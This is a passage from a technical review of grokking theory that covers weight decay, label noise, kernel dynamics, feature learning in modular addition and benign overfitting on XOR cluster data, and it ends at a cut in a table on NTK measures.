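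In regression, by contrast, squared loss lets the residuals vanish, and plain gradient flow then stops. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) write in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that, to their knowledge, regression cannot produce grokking without weight decay. This appears to contradict the polynomial model of Kumar and colleagues, which groks under plain gradient descent, but the two claims rest on different definitions. Boursier and colleagues have in mind a network whose training loss has already reached zero, whereas the polynomial model still has residuals when its features change.

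### Label noise and other sources of a late preference

Random noise can also move a network between solutions after it has fitted its training data. In label-noise training, each step adds a fresh random number to the target of the current example. Lyu and colleagues use a 2022 result by Li, Wang and Arora to show that label noise makes a diagonal linear network grok in test loss without weight decay.

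The task is regression on Gaussian inputs with d coordinates, only κ of which affect the target. The number of training examples lies between order κ log d and a fixed fraction of d. For a small learning rate η, training has two stages:

- After about 1/ηᵃ steps, for any a between 1 and 2, the network is still at the solution that noise-free gradient flow would reach. Its training loss is essentially zero, but its test loss remains above a fixed fraction of the target's squared norm.
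- After about T/η² steps, the network has moved to another solution with zero training loss. Its test loss approaches zero as T grows.

At η = 0.001, for example, the second stage takes on the order of a million steps. The noise keeps disturbing the weights, which on average pushes them towards solutions where the loss is less sharply curved. In this network, flatter solutions also have smaller weights. At a perfect fit, the total curvature of the squared loss is twice the average squared length of the output's gradient. For standard Gaussian inputs, that average is 4 Σ (uₖ² + vₖ²), four times the squared weight norm. Label noise and weight decay therefore favour the same sparse solutions here, although flatness and a small norm need not coincide in other networks.

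The label-noise transition is less sharp than the weight-decay transition. With label noise, moving from the first solution to the second requires training time to scale with a higher power of 1/η, whereas in the weight-decay theorems a small percentage increase in training time is enough.

A penalty on a classifier's outputs can also make late training prefer a different solution from early training. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) studies linear classifiers with such a penalty. These classifiers first overfit in the direction that unpenalized training prefers, then move to a solution that generalizes. The delay grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. Their features are fixed, so early and late training can prefer different solutions even when the kernel never changes.

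### Beyond smooth homogeneous networks

Several results from 2025 and 2026 relax the assumptions of Lyu and colleagues, but most cover only part of their argument.

For ReLU networks, the late preference was already on firm ground. *ImpMIA* (2025), a paper on detecting which examples a network trained on, restates the relevant theorem. If a homogeneous ReLU network trained by gradient flow on logistic loss ever classifies all its training examples correctly, its weights converge in direction to a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. With weight decay, any point where training stops has a similar form, because the weights are again a combination of the examples' gradients with non-negative coefficients. Neither statement gives the time at which a network leaves the kernel solution. Lyu and colleagues suggest that one could extend their own proof to ReLU networks with a generalized notion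 of gradient, but they leave this undone. (The theorem of Xu and colleagues on XOR data does cover a ReLU network, but it makes specific assumptions about the data.)

Finite step sizes make ReLU networks even harder to analyze. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) studies gradient descent on just three data points. It bounds the lowest loss that training reaches, as long as the weights stay within a certain region, and describes obstacles to convergence from some starting points.

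*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) shows that the late preference also holds for networks that are only approximately homogeneous. It compares such a network with a homogeneous one, and the difference between them matters less as the weights grow. That argument applies to training without weight decay, where the weights grow forever. It doesn't carry over directly to the faster transition, in which weight decay first shrinks the weights.

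Boursier and colleagues cover both phases without assuming homogeneity. As λ goes to zero, the network first follows the path it would take without weight decay, and at times of order 1/λ it starts to drift towards smaller weights while still fitting the data. This time has no log σ factor because the initial weights stay fixed as λ shrinks. The theorem requires a smooth loss, which again excludes ReLU. It also requires the weights to stay bounded without weight decay, which excludes classification of perfectly separable data. The first solution doesn't have to be a kernel solution, so the theorem describes a more general process than a lazy-to-rich transition.

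Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks*, analyze ordinary gradient descent instead of gradient flow and replace homogeneity with an approximate version. They bound the test error by a sum of terms, one for the training fit and one for how much the network's predictions vary between nearby inputs. Grokking can occur when the first term becomes small before the second does, provided the network then stays close to a perfect fit long enough for the second to shrink. This gives a sufficient condition for delayed generalization in a broad family of networks, but it doesn't identify the early or the late solution, and it assumes infinitely differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU.

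The choice of optimizer also affects the late solution. Most grokking experiments with transformers use Adam or AdamW, whereas the theorems of Lyu and colleagues concern gradient flow. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) derives KKT conditions for Adam and for Muon, a newer optimizer, that measure the size of the weights with a norm matched to each optimizer. A network trained with Adam may therefore reach a different solution than it would with gradient descent on the same data.

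## What keeps features changing after the training data are fitted?

Networks that grok acquire their most useful features after their training accuracy reaches 100%. This needs explaining because training data change a network's weights only through the residuals, so a network that fits its training data perfectly should learn nothing more from them.

Residuals can remain non-zero even at perfect accuracy. In the polynomial model, some persist because the initial kernel fits certain parts of the target very slowly, but these can eventually vanish. Weight decay produces residuals that last as long as training continues. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, a preprint from September 2026, bases its explanation of grokking on these lasting residuals, for homogeneous networks trained with squared loss.

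### The residual that weight decay leaves

Let the loss be half the sum of squared residuals, plus weight decay. As before, J contains the gradient of the output for each training example, so the kernel matrix is K = JJᵀ. Under gradient flow the weights follow

dw/dt = −Jᵀr − λw

and the residuals change by J times this:

dr/dt = −Kr − λJw

In a homogeneous network of degree L, Jw equals L times the output. (To see this, differentiate f(cw) = c^L f(w) with respect to c and set c = 1.) The output is y + r, so

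dr/dt = −(K + LλI)r − Lλy

If the kernel stays fixed, each part of the residual settles at a definite value. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, where the labels have the component y, it is

r = −Lλy/(μ + Lλ)

The minus sign means the output falls short of the target. A two-layer ReLU network without biases has L = 2. With λ = 0.01, its output falls short by about 2% in directions where μ = 1 and by 50% where μ = 0.02. The largest relative errors therefore remain in the directions that the current features represent worst.

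The formula holds for the toy network f = ab with target 1. With weight decay, training ends at a = b = √(1 − λ), so the output falls short of the target by λ. The final kernel is a² + b² = 2(1 − λ), and substituting it into the formula gives the same shortfall, 2λ/(2(1 − λ) + 2λ) = λ.

Most software averages the squared loss over examples and outputs, which makes weight decay stronger relative to the loss. In one of the study's runs, on addition modulo 97, λ was 0.000025. But the average ran over 2,376 examples with 97 outputs each, and correcting for this gives a λ of 2.88 in the formula. For the network to produce even half of the target's component along a direction, that direction needs an eigenvalue of about 5.8.

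Once the residual has settled, it pushes the training outputs up exactly as fast as weight decay pulls them down. This balance holds for the outputs but not for each weight, so the weights can keep drifting, and in a real network their gradients drift too.

### How the residual changes the kernel

In a network of degree 2, the kernel's rate of change has two terms. One comes from weight decay, which shrinks the kernel in every direction at rate 2λ because the kernel scales with the square of the weights' size. The other is proportional to the residual and can strengthen the kernel in some directions.

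The full equation is too complicated to solve, so the study follows a single direction. For modular addition this is a pattern of sines and cosines that the target contains. If μ now stands for the kernel's strength along that direction, and r and y for the residual and target components, the model is

dr/dt = −(μ + 2λ)r − 2λy

dμ/dt = −gr − 2λμ

The coupling g measures how strongly the residual changes the kernel. If g is positive, an output that falls short of its target strengthens the kernel along this direction. The stronger kernel then reduces the shortfall, which slows the kernel's growth.

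Suppose the residual settles much faster than the kernel changes. Putting its settled value into the second equation gives

dμ/dt = 2λ[gy/(μ + 2λ) − μ]

Both terms carry a factor of λ. Weight decay shrinks the kernel directly, and it also maintains the residual that makes the kernel grow. Halving λ halves the speed of both, so kernel growth takes a time proportional to 1/λ, or a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). The kernel strength comes to rest at

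μ = −λ + √(λ² + gy)

Directions with no target component have y = 0, and their strength decays to zero.

The assumption that the residual settles quickly is accurate in strong directions, where little residual remains, but poor in weak directions, where a large residual remains and the assumption matters most. The residual settles at rate μ + 2λ, where μ is larger in stronger directions, while weight decay changes the kernel at rate 2λ. For λ = 0.01, the first rate is 51 times the second when μ = 1, but only twice the second when μ = 0.02.

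A leftover residual also doesn't guarantee that the kernel grows. The network f = ab, whose kernel is a² + b², obeys the two equations exactly, with g = 4ab. Since a² + b² is never less than 2ab, the kernel must be about 2 or more once ab is close to 1. It also settles at roughly 2, so if training starts at a = 10, weight decay shrinks it from about 100 to about 2. The kernel can grow after fitting only if some direction is still below its final strength when the network already classifies its training examples correctly.

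### Gradual growth and sudden accuracy

The kernel grows smoothly in this model, yet test accuracy can jump. A test example counts as correct once the right answer has the highest score, so each example switches from wrong to right at a particular kernel strength. Suppose μ rises steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 and every test example switches between 0.50 and 0.55. Accuracy then goes from zero to 100% during about 6% of the rise. The test loss has no such thresholds and should fall more gradually.

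To predict when the network generalizes, the study replaces all these switching points with one threshold, μ₁. Since the kernel's resting strength falls as λ rises, the kernel can reach the threshold only if λ is below a critical value,

(gy − μ₁²)/(2μ₁)

For example, if gy = 1 and μ₁ = 0.8, the critical value is 0.225. Just below this value, the kernel almost stops changing as it approaches the threshold. The delay grows only logarithmically, so each tenfold reduction in the distance to the critical value adds about the same amount of time.

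Still stronger weight decay can keep the network from fitting even its training data. Too large a learning rate η also makes gradient descent unstable. For a fixed kernel, this happens when η exceeds 2/(μ_max + 2λ), where μ_max is the largest eigenvalue.

### The two grids

The study tested these predictions by training networks over a wide range of learning rates and weight decays. All of them learned addition modulo 23 from 368 of the 529 pairs, using squared loss and plain gradient descent on the full training set:

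| | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One hidden layer of 256 ReLU units, no biases | One block of width 32 with four attention heads |
| Learning rates × weight decays | 84 × 90 | 42 × 45 |
| Number of runs | 7,560 | 1,890 |
| Updates per run | 24,000 | 60,000 |
| Smallest ηλ that generalizes in time | About 0.00011 | About 0.000017 |

(Here the MLP is a complete network, not a block within a transformer.)

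In both grids, runs with a small ηλ memorized the training data, but training ended before they generalized. Runs with a larger ηλ generalized unless very strong decay or a very large learning rate prevented a good fit. Multiplying the boundary values in the last row by the number of updates shows that the MLP needs about 2.6/(ηλ) updates to generalize and the transformer about 1.0/(ηλ). Among transformers that generalized, the median time to 80% test accuracy was 0.92/(ηλ).

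The transformer result matters because attention, biases and normalization all break homogeneity. The experiment also uses plain gradient descent, which avoids the AdamW problems that complicate the output-scale experiments. But every run in a grid used the same random seed, and both grids used the same split of the data. The study also counts a run as grokking whenever training and test accuracy both end above 90%, even if they rose together, so the grids show which settings led to generalization by the end of training, but not whether it was delayed.

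The learning rate at the boundary between memorizing and generalizing is only roughly proportional to 1/λ. For weak decay in the MLP grid, reducing λ tenfold raised the learning rate required for generalization about 15-fold, compared with about 8-fold on the study's fitted curve.

The fitted values also look strange because they put the kernel's starting strength (0.92818 in rescaled units) only 0.03% below the threshold (0.92849). The kernel would cross such a small gap far too quickly, so the fit multiplies all crossing times by a free factor of 24.8. The study treats these numbers as effective values and does not claim that they measure actual kernel growth. The curve's agreement with the grid shows that an equation of this form can describe the boundary, but it provides little evidence for the mechanism because the curve has four adjustable parameters. The 1/(ηλ) timing does not support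 this mechanism either, because Kim's linear models share it.

The critical decay is hard to test for a similar reason. Its fitted value is 0.0007, while the observed limit for fitting the training data is 0.00084. Networks could fit the data but never generalize, because their kernel cannot grow enough, only in the narrow range between these values.

### Which assumptions has the study checked?

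More direct evidence comes from a study of a single MLP trained on addition modulo 97. Wave-like patterns in the network's NTK, averaged over pairs of output labels, sharpened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, when training accuracy had largely stopped rising. This shows that features were still changing. But normalizing the kernel removed its overall size, so the patterns don't show whether the strength μ grew as the equation predicts.

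Another prediction is that a kernel that starts closer to the threshold should cross it sooner. This happened in the 40-pair experiment described earlier, where a penalty improved the kernel's early alignment and the mean time to 50% test accuracy fell from 20,200 updates to about 13,500.

The remaining assumptions have less support:

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The network is homogeneous | True of the MLPs by design, false for the transformer |
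| One direction evolves almost independently of the others | The wave-like patterns make this plausible, but the study doesn't measure the mixing between directions |
| The coupling g is positive and nearly constant | The study gives a formula for measuring g during training but reports no measurements |
| The residual settles faster than the kernel changes | The study assumes this |
| Test examples switch at similar kernel strengths | The study assumes this |

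The most important gap is the coupling g, whose sign homogeneity does not determine. If g were negative, the leftover residual would weaken the kernel along the task direction. Measuring g in a few of the runs would test the mechanism far more directly than recording only accuracy in thousands of them.

### How the labels reach the hidden layer

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyzes the individual hidden neurons of a two-layer network and divides training into three stages. In the first, the readout weights learn to fit the data using the random features of the hidden layer, which barely changes. This is a narrow form of lazy training because only the readout layer learns.

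A hidden neuron receives an error signal from each training example, equal to the example's error multiplied by the neuron's readout weights. These weights start out random, so the signal is mostly noise at first. By the end of the first stage, the weights contain information about the labels. Weight decay also keeps the error from vanishing. Along an eigenvector of the readout layer's kernel with eigenvalue ν, the output falls short of the labels by a fraction λ/(ν + λ). This is the earlier formula with L = 1, because the output is linear in the readout weights while the hidden layer stays fixed.

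Tian shows that for a wide hidden layer with random weights, the signal then becomes approximately proportional to

λYYᵀF

F contains each neuron's response to each example, and Y contains the one-hot labels, both with their averages over the examples subtracted. Each entry of this product is the sum of one neuron's responses to all examples with the same label. Each example therefore pushes a neuron to respond more strongly if the neuron already responds strongly to other examples with the same label.

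In the second stage, this signal teaches the hidden neurons. Each neuron's signal depends only on its own responses, so the neurons learn independently. Tian proves that each one climbs an energy function,

E(w) = ½‖Yᵀφ(Xw)‖²

where X contains the inputs and φ is the neuron's response function. The energy is large when the neuron's total response differs greatly between answers.

Modular addition shows what such neurons learn. Suppose a neuron adds a cosine of a to a cosine of b with the same frequency and squares the result. If the two cosines have angles A and B, the square contains 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A + B) + cos(A − B). When we add the responses to all pairs with the same sum, the cos(A − B) terms cancel and the cos(A + B) terms remain, so the total depends on the answer even though the neuron never received the sum as an input. Tian proves that for squaring neurons, an odd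 modulus and the complete addition table, all local maxima of the energy have this single-frequency form, with any phase. Nanda and colleagues found the same kind of features in their transformer.

With incomplete data, on the order of p log p examples are enough to preserve these maxima. At p = 97, this is about 440 pairs, or 5% of the table, ignoring constant factors. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches them. When data are scarce, feature learning can itself end in memorization. In one experiment with 20% of the table at p = 127, small learning rates led to generalizing features, while a larger one led to memorizing features with higher energy.

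In the third stage, the neurons' responses begin to overlap, and the neurons no longer learn independently. Neurons with similar responses push each other apart. Once the network has learned some frequencies, the error signal points towards those it hasn't learned. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* leaves out these interactions because it follows a single direction.

Tian tested this sequence on addition modulo 71, using 2,048 hidden neurons and training on 40% of the addition table. The network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. The readout weights changed sharply before the hidden weights did. Around epoch 100, the signal to the hidden layer was larger with weight decay than without it. These results, averaged over 15 seeds, support the proposed order. But Tian does not derive when the transitions between stages occur, so the theory explains why weight decay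 speeds up feature learning but does not predict the length of the delay.

Tian also stresses that weight decay is sufficient but not necessary for features to form. If the readout weights start close to zero, the signal λYYᵀF has a counterpart at the beginning of training, which grows with time instead of with λ, so features can start to form before the error vanishes. Tian suggests that this happens in Kumar and colleagues' runs without weight decay, because plain gradient descent takes a long time to finish fitting.

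However, the paper says Kumar and colleagues found that a larger output scale α makes grokking faster, when they found the opposite. The discrepancy probably comes from the learning rate. In Tian's formula, the early signal is proportional to α at a fixed learning rate, but Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by α², which slows feature learning at large α.

### Feature learning at equilibrium

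Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, connect the kernel and the residual without following training over time. They add random noise to gradient descent with weight decay and let it run until the distribution of the weights stops changing. At that point, the average output is

f = Q(Q + vI)⁻¹y

where Q is the kernel that the hidden neurons' responses produce and v is the strength of the noise. Along an eigenvector of Q with eigenvalue q, the output falls short by a fraction v/(q + v). Noise takes the place of weight decay in the earlier formula.

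The kernel in turn depends on the residuals. A weight vector is more likely if its neuron's responses correlate with the residuals, and less likely if the vector is long. The term that favors correlation has the same form as Tian's energy, with the residuals in place of the labels. Because the kernel and the residuals determine each other, Rubin and colleagues solve the equations for both together, which they call the adaptive-kernel approach.

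Rubin and colleagues find three phases as the training set grows or the noise weakens. At first, every neuron's weights fluctuate around zero, with somewhat larger fluctuations in useful directions. In the next phase, some neurons specialize in a feature of the target while others remain near zero. Finally, all of them specialize. Rubin and colleagues compare the middle phase to water vapour condensing into droplets. The two groups of neurons can coexist over a range of conditions because the residual shrinks as more neurons specialize, which makes further specialization less favourable.

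Rubin and colleagues tested the theory on a target with a linear part and a cubic part that depend on the same direction. With 150 input dimensions, 700 neurons and 3,000 examples, networks began to learn the cubic part once the noise dropped below a fairly sharp threshold. The corresponding infinitely wide network would need about 500,000 examples to learn it. Rubin and colleagues suggest that the neurons learn the right direction from the easy linear part and then reuse it for the cubic part. They say that more work is needed to prove that this reduces the number of examples required.

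In a numerical solution of the equations for modular addition at p = 401, the shortfall in the output fell from essentially the entire target to about 70% of it during the mixed phase. The calculation is for networks that train on the complete addition table, so there are no held-out sums on which to test for late generalization.

The main approximation in both models replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the gap between training and test error. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they show in separate experiments that the feature-learning effects also occur in finite training sets where a gap exists. Their theory explains how features can appear abruptly when the amount of data or noise changes. Applying it to a delay during training, when both are fixed, requires an analogy between more training time and more data. They give reasons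 for this analogy but do not derive it.

Several solutions may fit the training data equally well. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) rank them by local learning coefficient. A low coefficient means a relatively large volume of nearby weights achieves almost the same loss, and Bayesian theory favours such solutions as data accumulate. The ranking does not predict when gradient descent moves from one solution to another, which Cullen and colleagues treat as a question of training dynamics.

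They expect grokking to lower the coefficient, but their formulas do not establish this. For addition modulo 53 with 1,024 squaring neurons, the coefficient is at most about 27,000 for a lazy memorizing solution and about 81,000 for a typical feature-learning one. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the first counts only the readout weights. The second would also be lower if many neurons duplicated one another. In 100 training runs, the estimated coefficient fell on average as validation accuracy rose. However, Cullen and colleagues found that their estimates could vary by orders of magnitude with the sampling method's settings, so only comparisons at fixed settings are meaningful.

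## What happens when a ReLU network learns noisy XOR clusters?

A classifier can reach 100% training accuracy while its training loss is still close to its initial value, so its weights keep changing even without weight decay. *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu et al., 2023) proves that a ReLU network can grok under these conditions. The network isn't lazy at the start, so the result tests how much the lazy-to-rich account of grokking depends on laziness.

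### The data and the network

The inputs form four clusters in D dimensions. Those centred at μ₁ and −μ₁ have label +1, and those centred at μ₂ and −μ₂ have label −1. The vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are perpendicular and have the same length ‖μ‖. Each input is one of the four centres plus Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. In the plane of the centres, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, as in the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"), so no straight line separates the classes. A small, constant fraction of the training labels are flipped at random, but the test labels are all correct.

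The network has N hidden neurons and computes

f(x) = Σ aⱼ φ(wⱼ · x)

where φ is the ReLU function. Each output weight aⱼ is 1/√N or −1/√N at random and never changes. Only the input weights wⱼ learn, by gradient descent on all n training examples with the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−yf)). There is no weight decay. Below, a positive neuron is one with a positive output weight, and an input activates a neuron if wⱼ · x is above zero.

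The flipped labels contradict the rule, so a network can fit them only by memorizing them. Overfitting here means fitting every training label, including the wrong ones. It is benign if the test error is close to the lowest possible, and catastrophic if the network does no better than guessing on test data.

### The theorem

With high probability when n and N are large, training goes as follows:

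- After one gradient step, the network classifies every training example according to its given label, flipped or not. Its test error is close to 50%.
- Between C·n^0.01 and √n steps, it still fits every training label, but its test error is close to zero.

Here C is a large constant that the paper doesn't specify. The overfitting is therefore catastrophic at first and benign later.

The theorem requires the centres to be far apart and the dimension D to be high enough that any two training inputs are still nearly perpendicular. Together, these conditions force D to exceed n^5.02, even before counting constants. The fraction of flipped labels and the learning rate η must be small, and the initial weights must be tiny compared with the first gradient step. The number of neurons need only grow very slowly with n.

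### Why one step fits every label but fails on new inputs

Because the initial weights are tiny, every score starts near zero, and every example has the same influence on the first step. That step moves neuron j by

(ηaⱼ/2n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

where the sum runs over the examples that activate the neuron, about half of the training set. In a wide network, the contributions of positive and negative neurons then combine into

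f(x) ≈ (η/8n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

with the sum now over all training examples. The ReLU has disappeared because φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, so the result is a linear function of x.

For a training input, one term in this sum is the input's label times its product with itself, which is about D. The other n − 1 terms are too small, even combined, to change the sum's sign. The network therefore predicts every training example's label, even when that label is wrong.

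A linear classifier always gives x and −x opposite labels, but the clusters at μ₁ and −μ₁ share a label, so it gets about half of new inputs wrong. The same symmetry made linear functions useless in the polynomial model of Kumar and colleagues.

The proof also shows which inputs the network gets wrong. For an input near μ₁, the sum depends mainly on whether the training set has more examples near μ₁ or near −μ₁, with flipped examples counting against their own cluster. At n = 10,000, each cluster has about 2,500 examples, and the difference between two clusters is typically about 70. The classifier therefore gets nearly all of one cluster right and nearly all of the opposite cluster wrong.

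### How the neurons turn towards the clusters

At the start, a neuron responds to about half of the examples in each cluster. By chance, it responds to slightly more examples from one cluster than from the opposite one. At n = 10,000, the counts for μ₁ and −μ₁ typically differ by about 35.

If we ignore the flipped labels, then after the first step nearly all 2,500 examples around μ₁ activate a positive neuron that leans towards μ₁, but still only about 1,250 of those around −μ₁ do. Each further step therefore pushes the neuron towards μ₁ with a surplus of about 1,250 examples instead of 35. Its component along μ₁ grows in proportion to the number of steps.

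When an example with label +1 activates a negative neuron, it instead pushes the neuron away. Because the dimension is so high, one push is usually enough to stop that example from activating the neuron again. After a few steps, hardly any examples around μ₁ or −μ₁ still move the neuron, so its component along μ₁ stays small. The paper proves this difference in growth between positive and negative neurons for the average over each group. The roles are reversed for μ₂. As a result, a new input near any of the four centres gets most of its score from neurons with the correct sign.

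The network can still fit the flipped labels because its weights also contain the noise of each training input. On a flipped training example, that example's own noise contributes a score proportional to D, which outweighs the clusters' contribution, proportional to about n‖μ‖². On a new input, the noise contributions from the n training examples have random signs and add up to only about √(nD). The clusters therefore determine the prediction on new inputs if n‖μ‖² is much larger than √(nD), or equivalently if n‖μ‖⁴/D is large. The theorem's bound on the test error shrinks exponentially in almost exactly this quantity.

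Whether the network learns the XOR rule before or after it memorizes the flipped labels depends on the length of the cluster centre vectors. The paper contrasts its result with earlier work by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, who studied the same kind of data with longer centre vectors. In their setting, the network learns the rule first. If training stops early, it classifies clean test data perfectly while its training error is still close to the fraction of flipped labels.

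### How long is the delay?

The start of the second period, C·n^0.01, hardly depends on the amount of data, since n^0.01 is only about 1.1 at n = 10,000. It is also only an upper bound on when the network begins to generalize. The theorem shows poor test accuracy only at step one, so it proves a delay of just one step. *To Grok Grokking*, which shares an author with the XOR paper, makes this criticism and notes that generalization could begin at the second step. Its own theorem allows an arbitrarily long delay, but only for ridge regression.

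The upper limit of √n steps, or 100 at n = 10,000, comes from the proof technique. The proof requires every example to keep nearly the same influence on the gradient, because otherwise the flipped examples could gain too much influence. The theorem does not rule out test accuracy falling again after √n steps.

The theorem also concerns only accuracy. Its limits on η and the number of steps keep every score below about n^(−1.5), which is one millionth at n = 10,000. Training and test loss therefore stay at about 0.693, the logistic loss of a network that outputs zero, and every training example keeps nearly the same weight in the gradient as at the start. The theorem doesn't show grokking under the loss-based definition of Kumar and colleagues.

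### The simulations

The paper's simulations averaged 100 runs with 200 training and 200 test examples. The inputs had 40,000 dimensions, the centres had a length of about 35, and 5% of the labels were flipped. The network had 1,000 neurons and an initial weight scale σ of 10⁻¹⁵.

With η = 10⁻¹², the network went from catastrophic to benign overfitting, as in the theorem. After one step, the positive neurons were about equally aligned with μ₁ and μ₂. After 15 steps, they pointed much more clearly towards μ₁ or −μ₁. With η = 10⁻¹⁶, the network went through the same sequence, but it both fit the training data and generalized later.

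These runs lie well outside the theorem's conditions. The table compares them with the limits that would apply if C were 1, although the theorem requires a large C and so sets stricter limits:

| Condition | Limit if C = 1 | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared centre length: at least n^0.51 √D | 2,980 | 1,250 |
| Dimension: at least n²‖μ‖² | 50 million | 40,000 |
| Learning rate: at most 1/(nD) | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹² or 10⁻¹⁶ |
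| Initialization scale: at most η‖μ‖²/(nN^1.5 D) | 5 × 10⁻²¹ for η = 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Neurons: at least n^0.02 | 2 | 1,000 |

With 200 examples, satisfying both of the first two conditions would take about 360 billion dimensions. The simulations therefore don't test the theorem under its own conditions, but they suggest that the behaviour occurs under much broader ones.

### Is this a transition from lazy to rich training?

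Since the output weights are fixed, the gradient with respect to wⱼ is aⱼx if x activates the neuron and zero otherwise. The NTK is therefore

K(x, x′) = (x · x′) × (the share of neurons that both inputs activate)

and it changes only when inputs start or stop activating neurons. Large initial weights prevent such switches and make training lazy. The theorem requires the opposite. At the simulation's sizes, its limit on the initial weights would make the first step over 100,000 times as long as a neuron's initial weight vector. For each training example, that step switches off about half of the neurons the example had activated. The gradients change immediately, so training is not lazy.

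Although the kernel doesn't stay fixed, the network's first solution is the one a lazy network would reach after one step. At initialization, about a quarter of the neurons are active on both of two unrelated inputs, so the kernel between them is approximately (x · x′)/4. If the output starts at zero, one gradient step on the linearized network gives a new input x the score (η/8n) Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x), which is the linear function derived above.

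The two simulations may differ in this respect. At η = 10⁻¹², the first step changes a neuron's response to each training input by about 16 times the response's typical initial size, so many activations switch at once, as in the theorem. The change is this large because the step lies mostly along the training inputs, even though it is only about 80% as long as the neuron's initial weight vector. At η = 10⁻¹⁶, a rough calculation suggests that the network needs on the order of 100 steps to fit its labels but about 600 to switch a typical activation. It would then fit the training data before most activations switch, which is lazy training, and learn the cluster directions later. The paper plots the neurons' directions but not the NTK, so this estimate still needs to be checked by direct measurement.

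The theorem's setting meets two of the three conditions that Kumar and colleagues give for grokking. The initial kernel suits the labels badly, and the training set contains enough information to find the clusters. The third condition, a lazy start, does not hold, so a network can fit its data before it generalizes without ever being lazy. However, the proved delay is only one step, so the theorem is weak evidence on whether laziness causes the long delays in other experiments. The mechanism also differs from the sharp transition that Lyu and colleagues proved, in which weight decay ends the lazy phase.

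### Later work on XOR and parity

Later and parallel work removes several of the theorem's restrictions, but only one at a time. None of the results below proves a long delay in a network that learns features from a fixed XOR training set.

Meng, Zou and Cao (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data*, remove the limit of √n steps. Each of their inputs has two patches, one with an XOR signal and one with Gaussian noise. The network applies the same neurons to both patches, and its output weights are again fixed. They prove that if the dimension is high enough, the network fits the training labels and its training loss falls below any chosen positive value.

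Meng and colleagues also prove a nearly exact condition for benign overfitting. For noise of variance 1, the test error is close to the best possible if n‖μ‖⁴/D is above some constant, and clearly worse if it is below a smaller constant. The XOR cluster theorem requires the same quantity to exceed about n². In the simulations accompanying that theorem, the value is roughly 7,800, well below n² = 40,000, so the weaker condition may explain why those networks generalized anyway. But Meng and colleagues describe only the end of training. They don't show an earlier stage in which the network fits its labels but fails on new inputs, so their theorem doesn't establish grokking.

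*Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (Braun and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a network in which both layers learn. The inputs form a single Gaussian cloud, and the label depends on whether the first two coordinates have the same sign. Many inputs lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the classes. Braun and Imaizumi prove that the neurons gather into four groups of similar strength, one for each quadrant, and that the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than the dimension D. The guaranteed loss shrinks very slowly as D grows, in proportion to 1/√(log log D). Ignoring an unknown constant factor, it is 0.62 for a million dimensions and 0.43 for 10¹⁰⁰. But the network correctly classifies inputs clearly away from the boundary with very high probability.

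The proof supports the account of how neurons find the clusters, but it uses fresh examples at every step, so it can't explain a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) found a longer delay in *Let Me Grok for You*. Each input had 80,000 coordinates. Two were 1 or −1, and their product was the label. The other 79,998 were 0.05 or −0.05. They trained both layers of a network with 2,048 hidden neurons on 400 examples, using weight decay and a standard initialization. The network fitted its training set by the fifth pass through the data and began to generalize around the 80th.

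They then removed the delay by giving the network features that a much smaller one had learned. A network with only three hidden neurons can't classify more than 75% of inputs correctly, because the task has four clusters. But after training, its neurons pointed to three of the four centres. A large network that receives the three numbers these neurons compute from each input before the ReLU fits the training set and generalizes almost perfectly after a single gradient step. They prove this under assumptions based on the small network's measured weights, and describe the step as feature learning, not kernel learning.

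This result supports the view that the network generalizes late because it has to find the cluster directions first. However, the change also reduces the input from 80,000 numbers to three, which removes most of the noise that a network could use to memorize individual examples. It therefore can't separate the benefit of better features from the benefit of less noise.

XOR is the smallest case of sparse parity, in which the label is the product of a few hidden coordinates, each 1 or −1. In the same paper, transferring features also removed the delay for the product of three coordinates out of 40. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay on products of two coordinates out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the test error plateaued for a long time before the networks grokked. Experiments on three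 problem sizes can't establish that the plateau is "arbitrarily long", as the paper describes it.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Leon, 2026) tests seven additions to a standard network on noisy XOR clusters and sparse parity. Homeostasis, which regulates how active each neuron is, gave the largest and most consistent improvement in generalization. This is compatible with the XOR proof, in which neuron activations are important, but the comparison doesn't show whether the networks started out lazy.

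## How is kernel change measured, and when does it happen?

Many of the experiments above record when a network generalizes, but not what happens to its kernel before then. The lazy-to-rich account predicts that the NTK stays close to its initial value while the network fits the training data and changes substantially only afterwards. Several groups have tested this prediction, and their results depend partly on what they measured.

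### Five measures and their costs

Experimenters save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and compute the NTK at each one. They compute the gradient of every output for every chosen input, then the inner product of every pair of gradients. With the 2,376 training sums and 97 outputs in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, each checkpoint would need 230,472 gradients, and the full kernel matrix would have about 53 billion entries, or 210 gigabytes at four bytes each. Experimenters therefore use fewer inputs, average over the outputs, or keep only one layer's part of the kernel.

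| Measure | What one compares | Cost |
|---|---|---|
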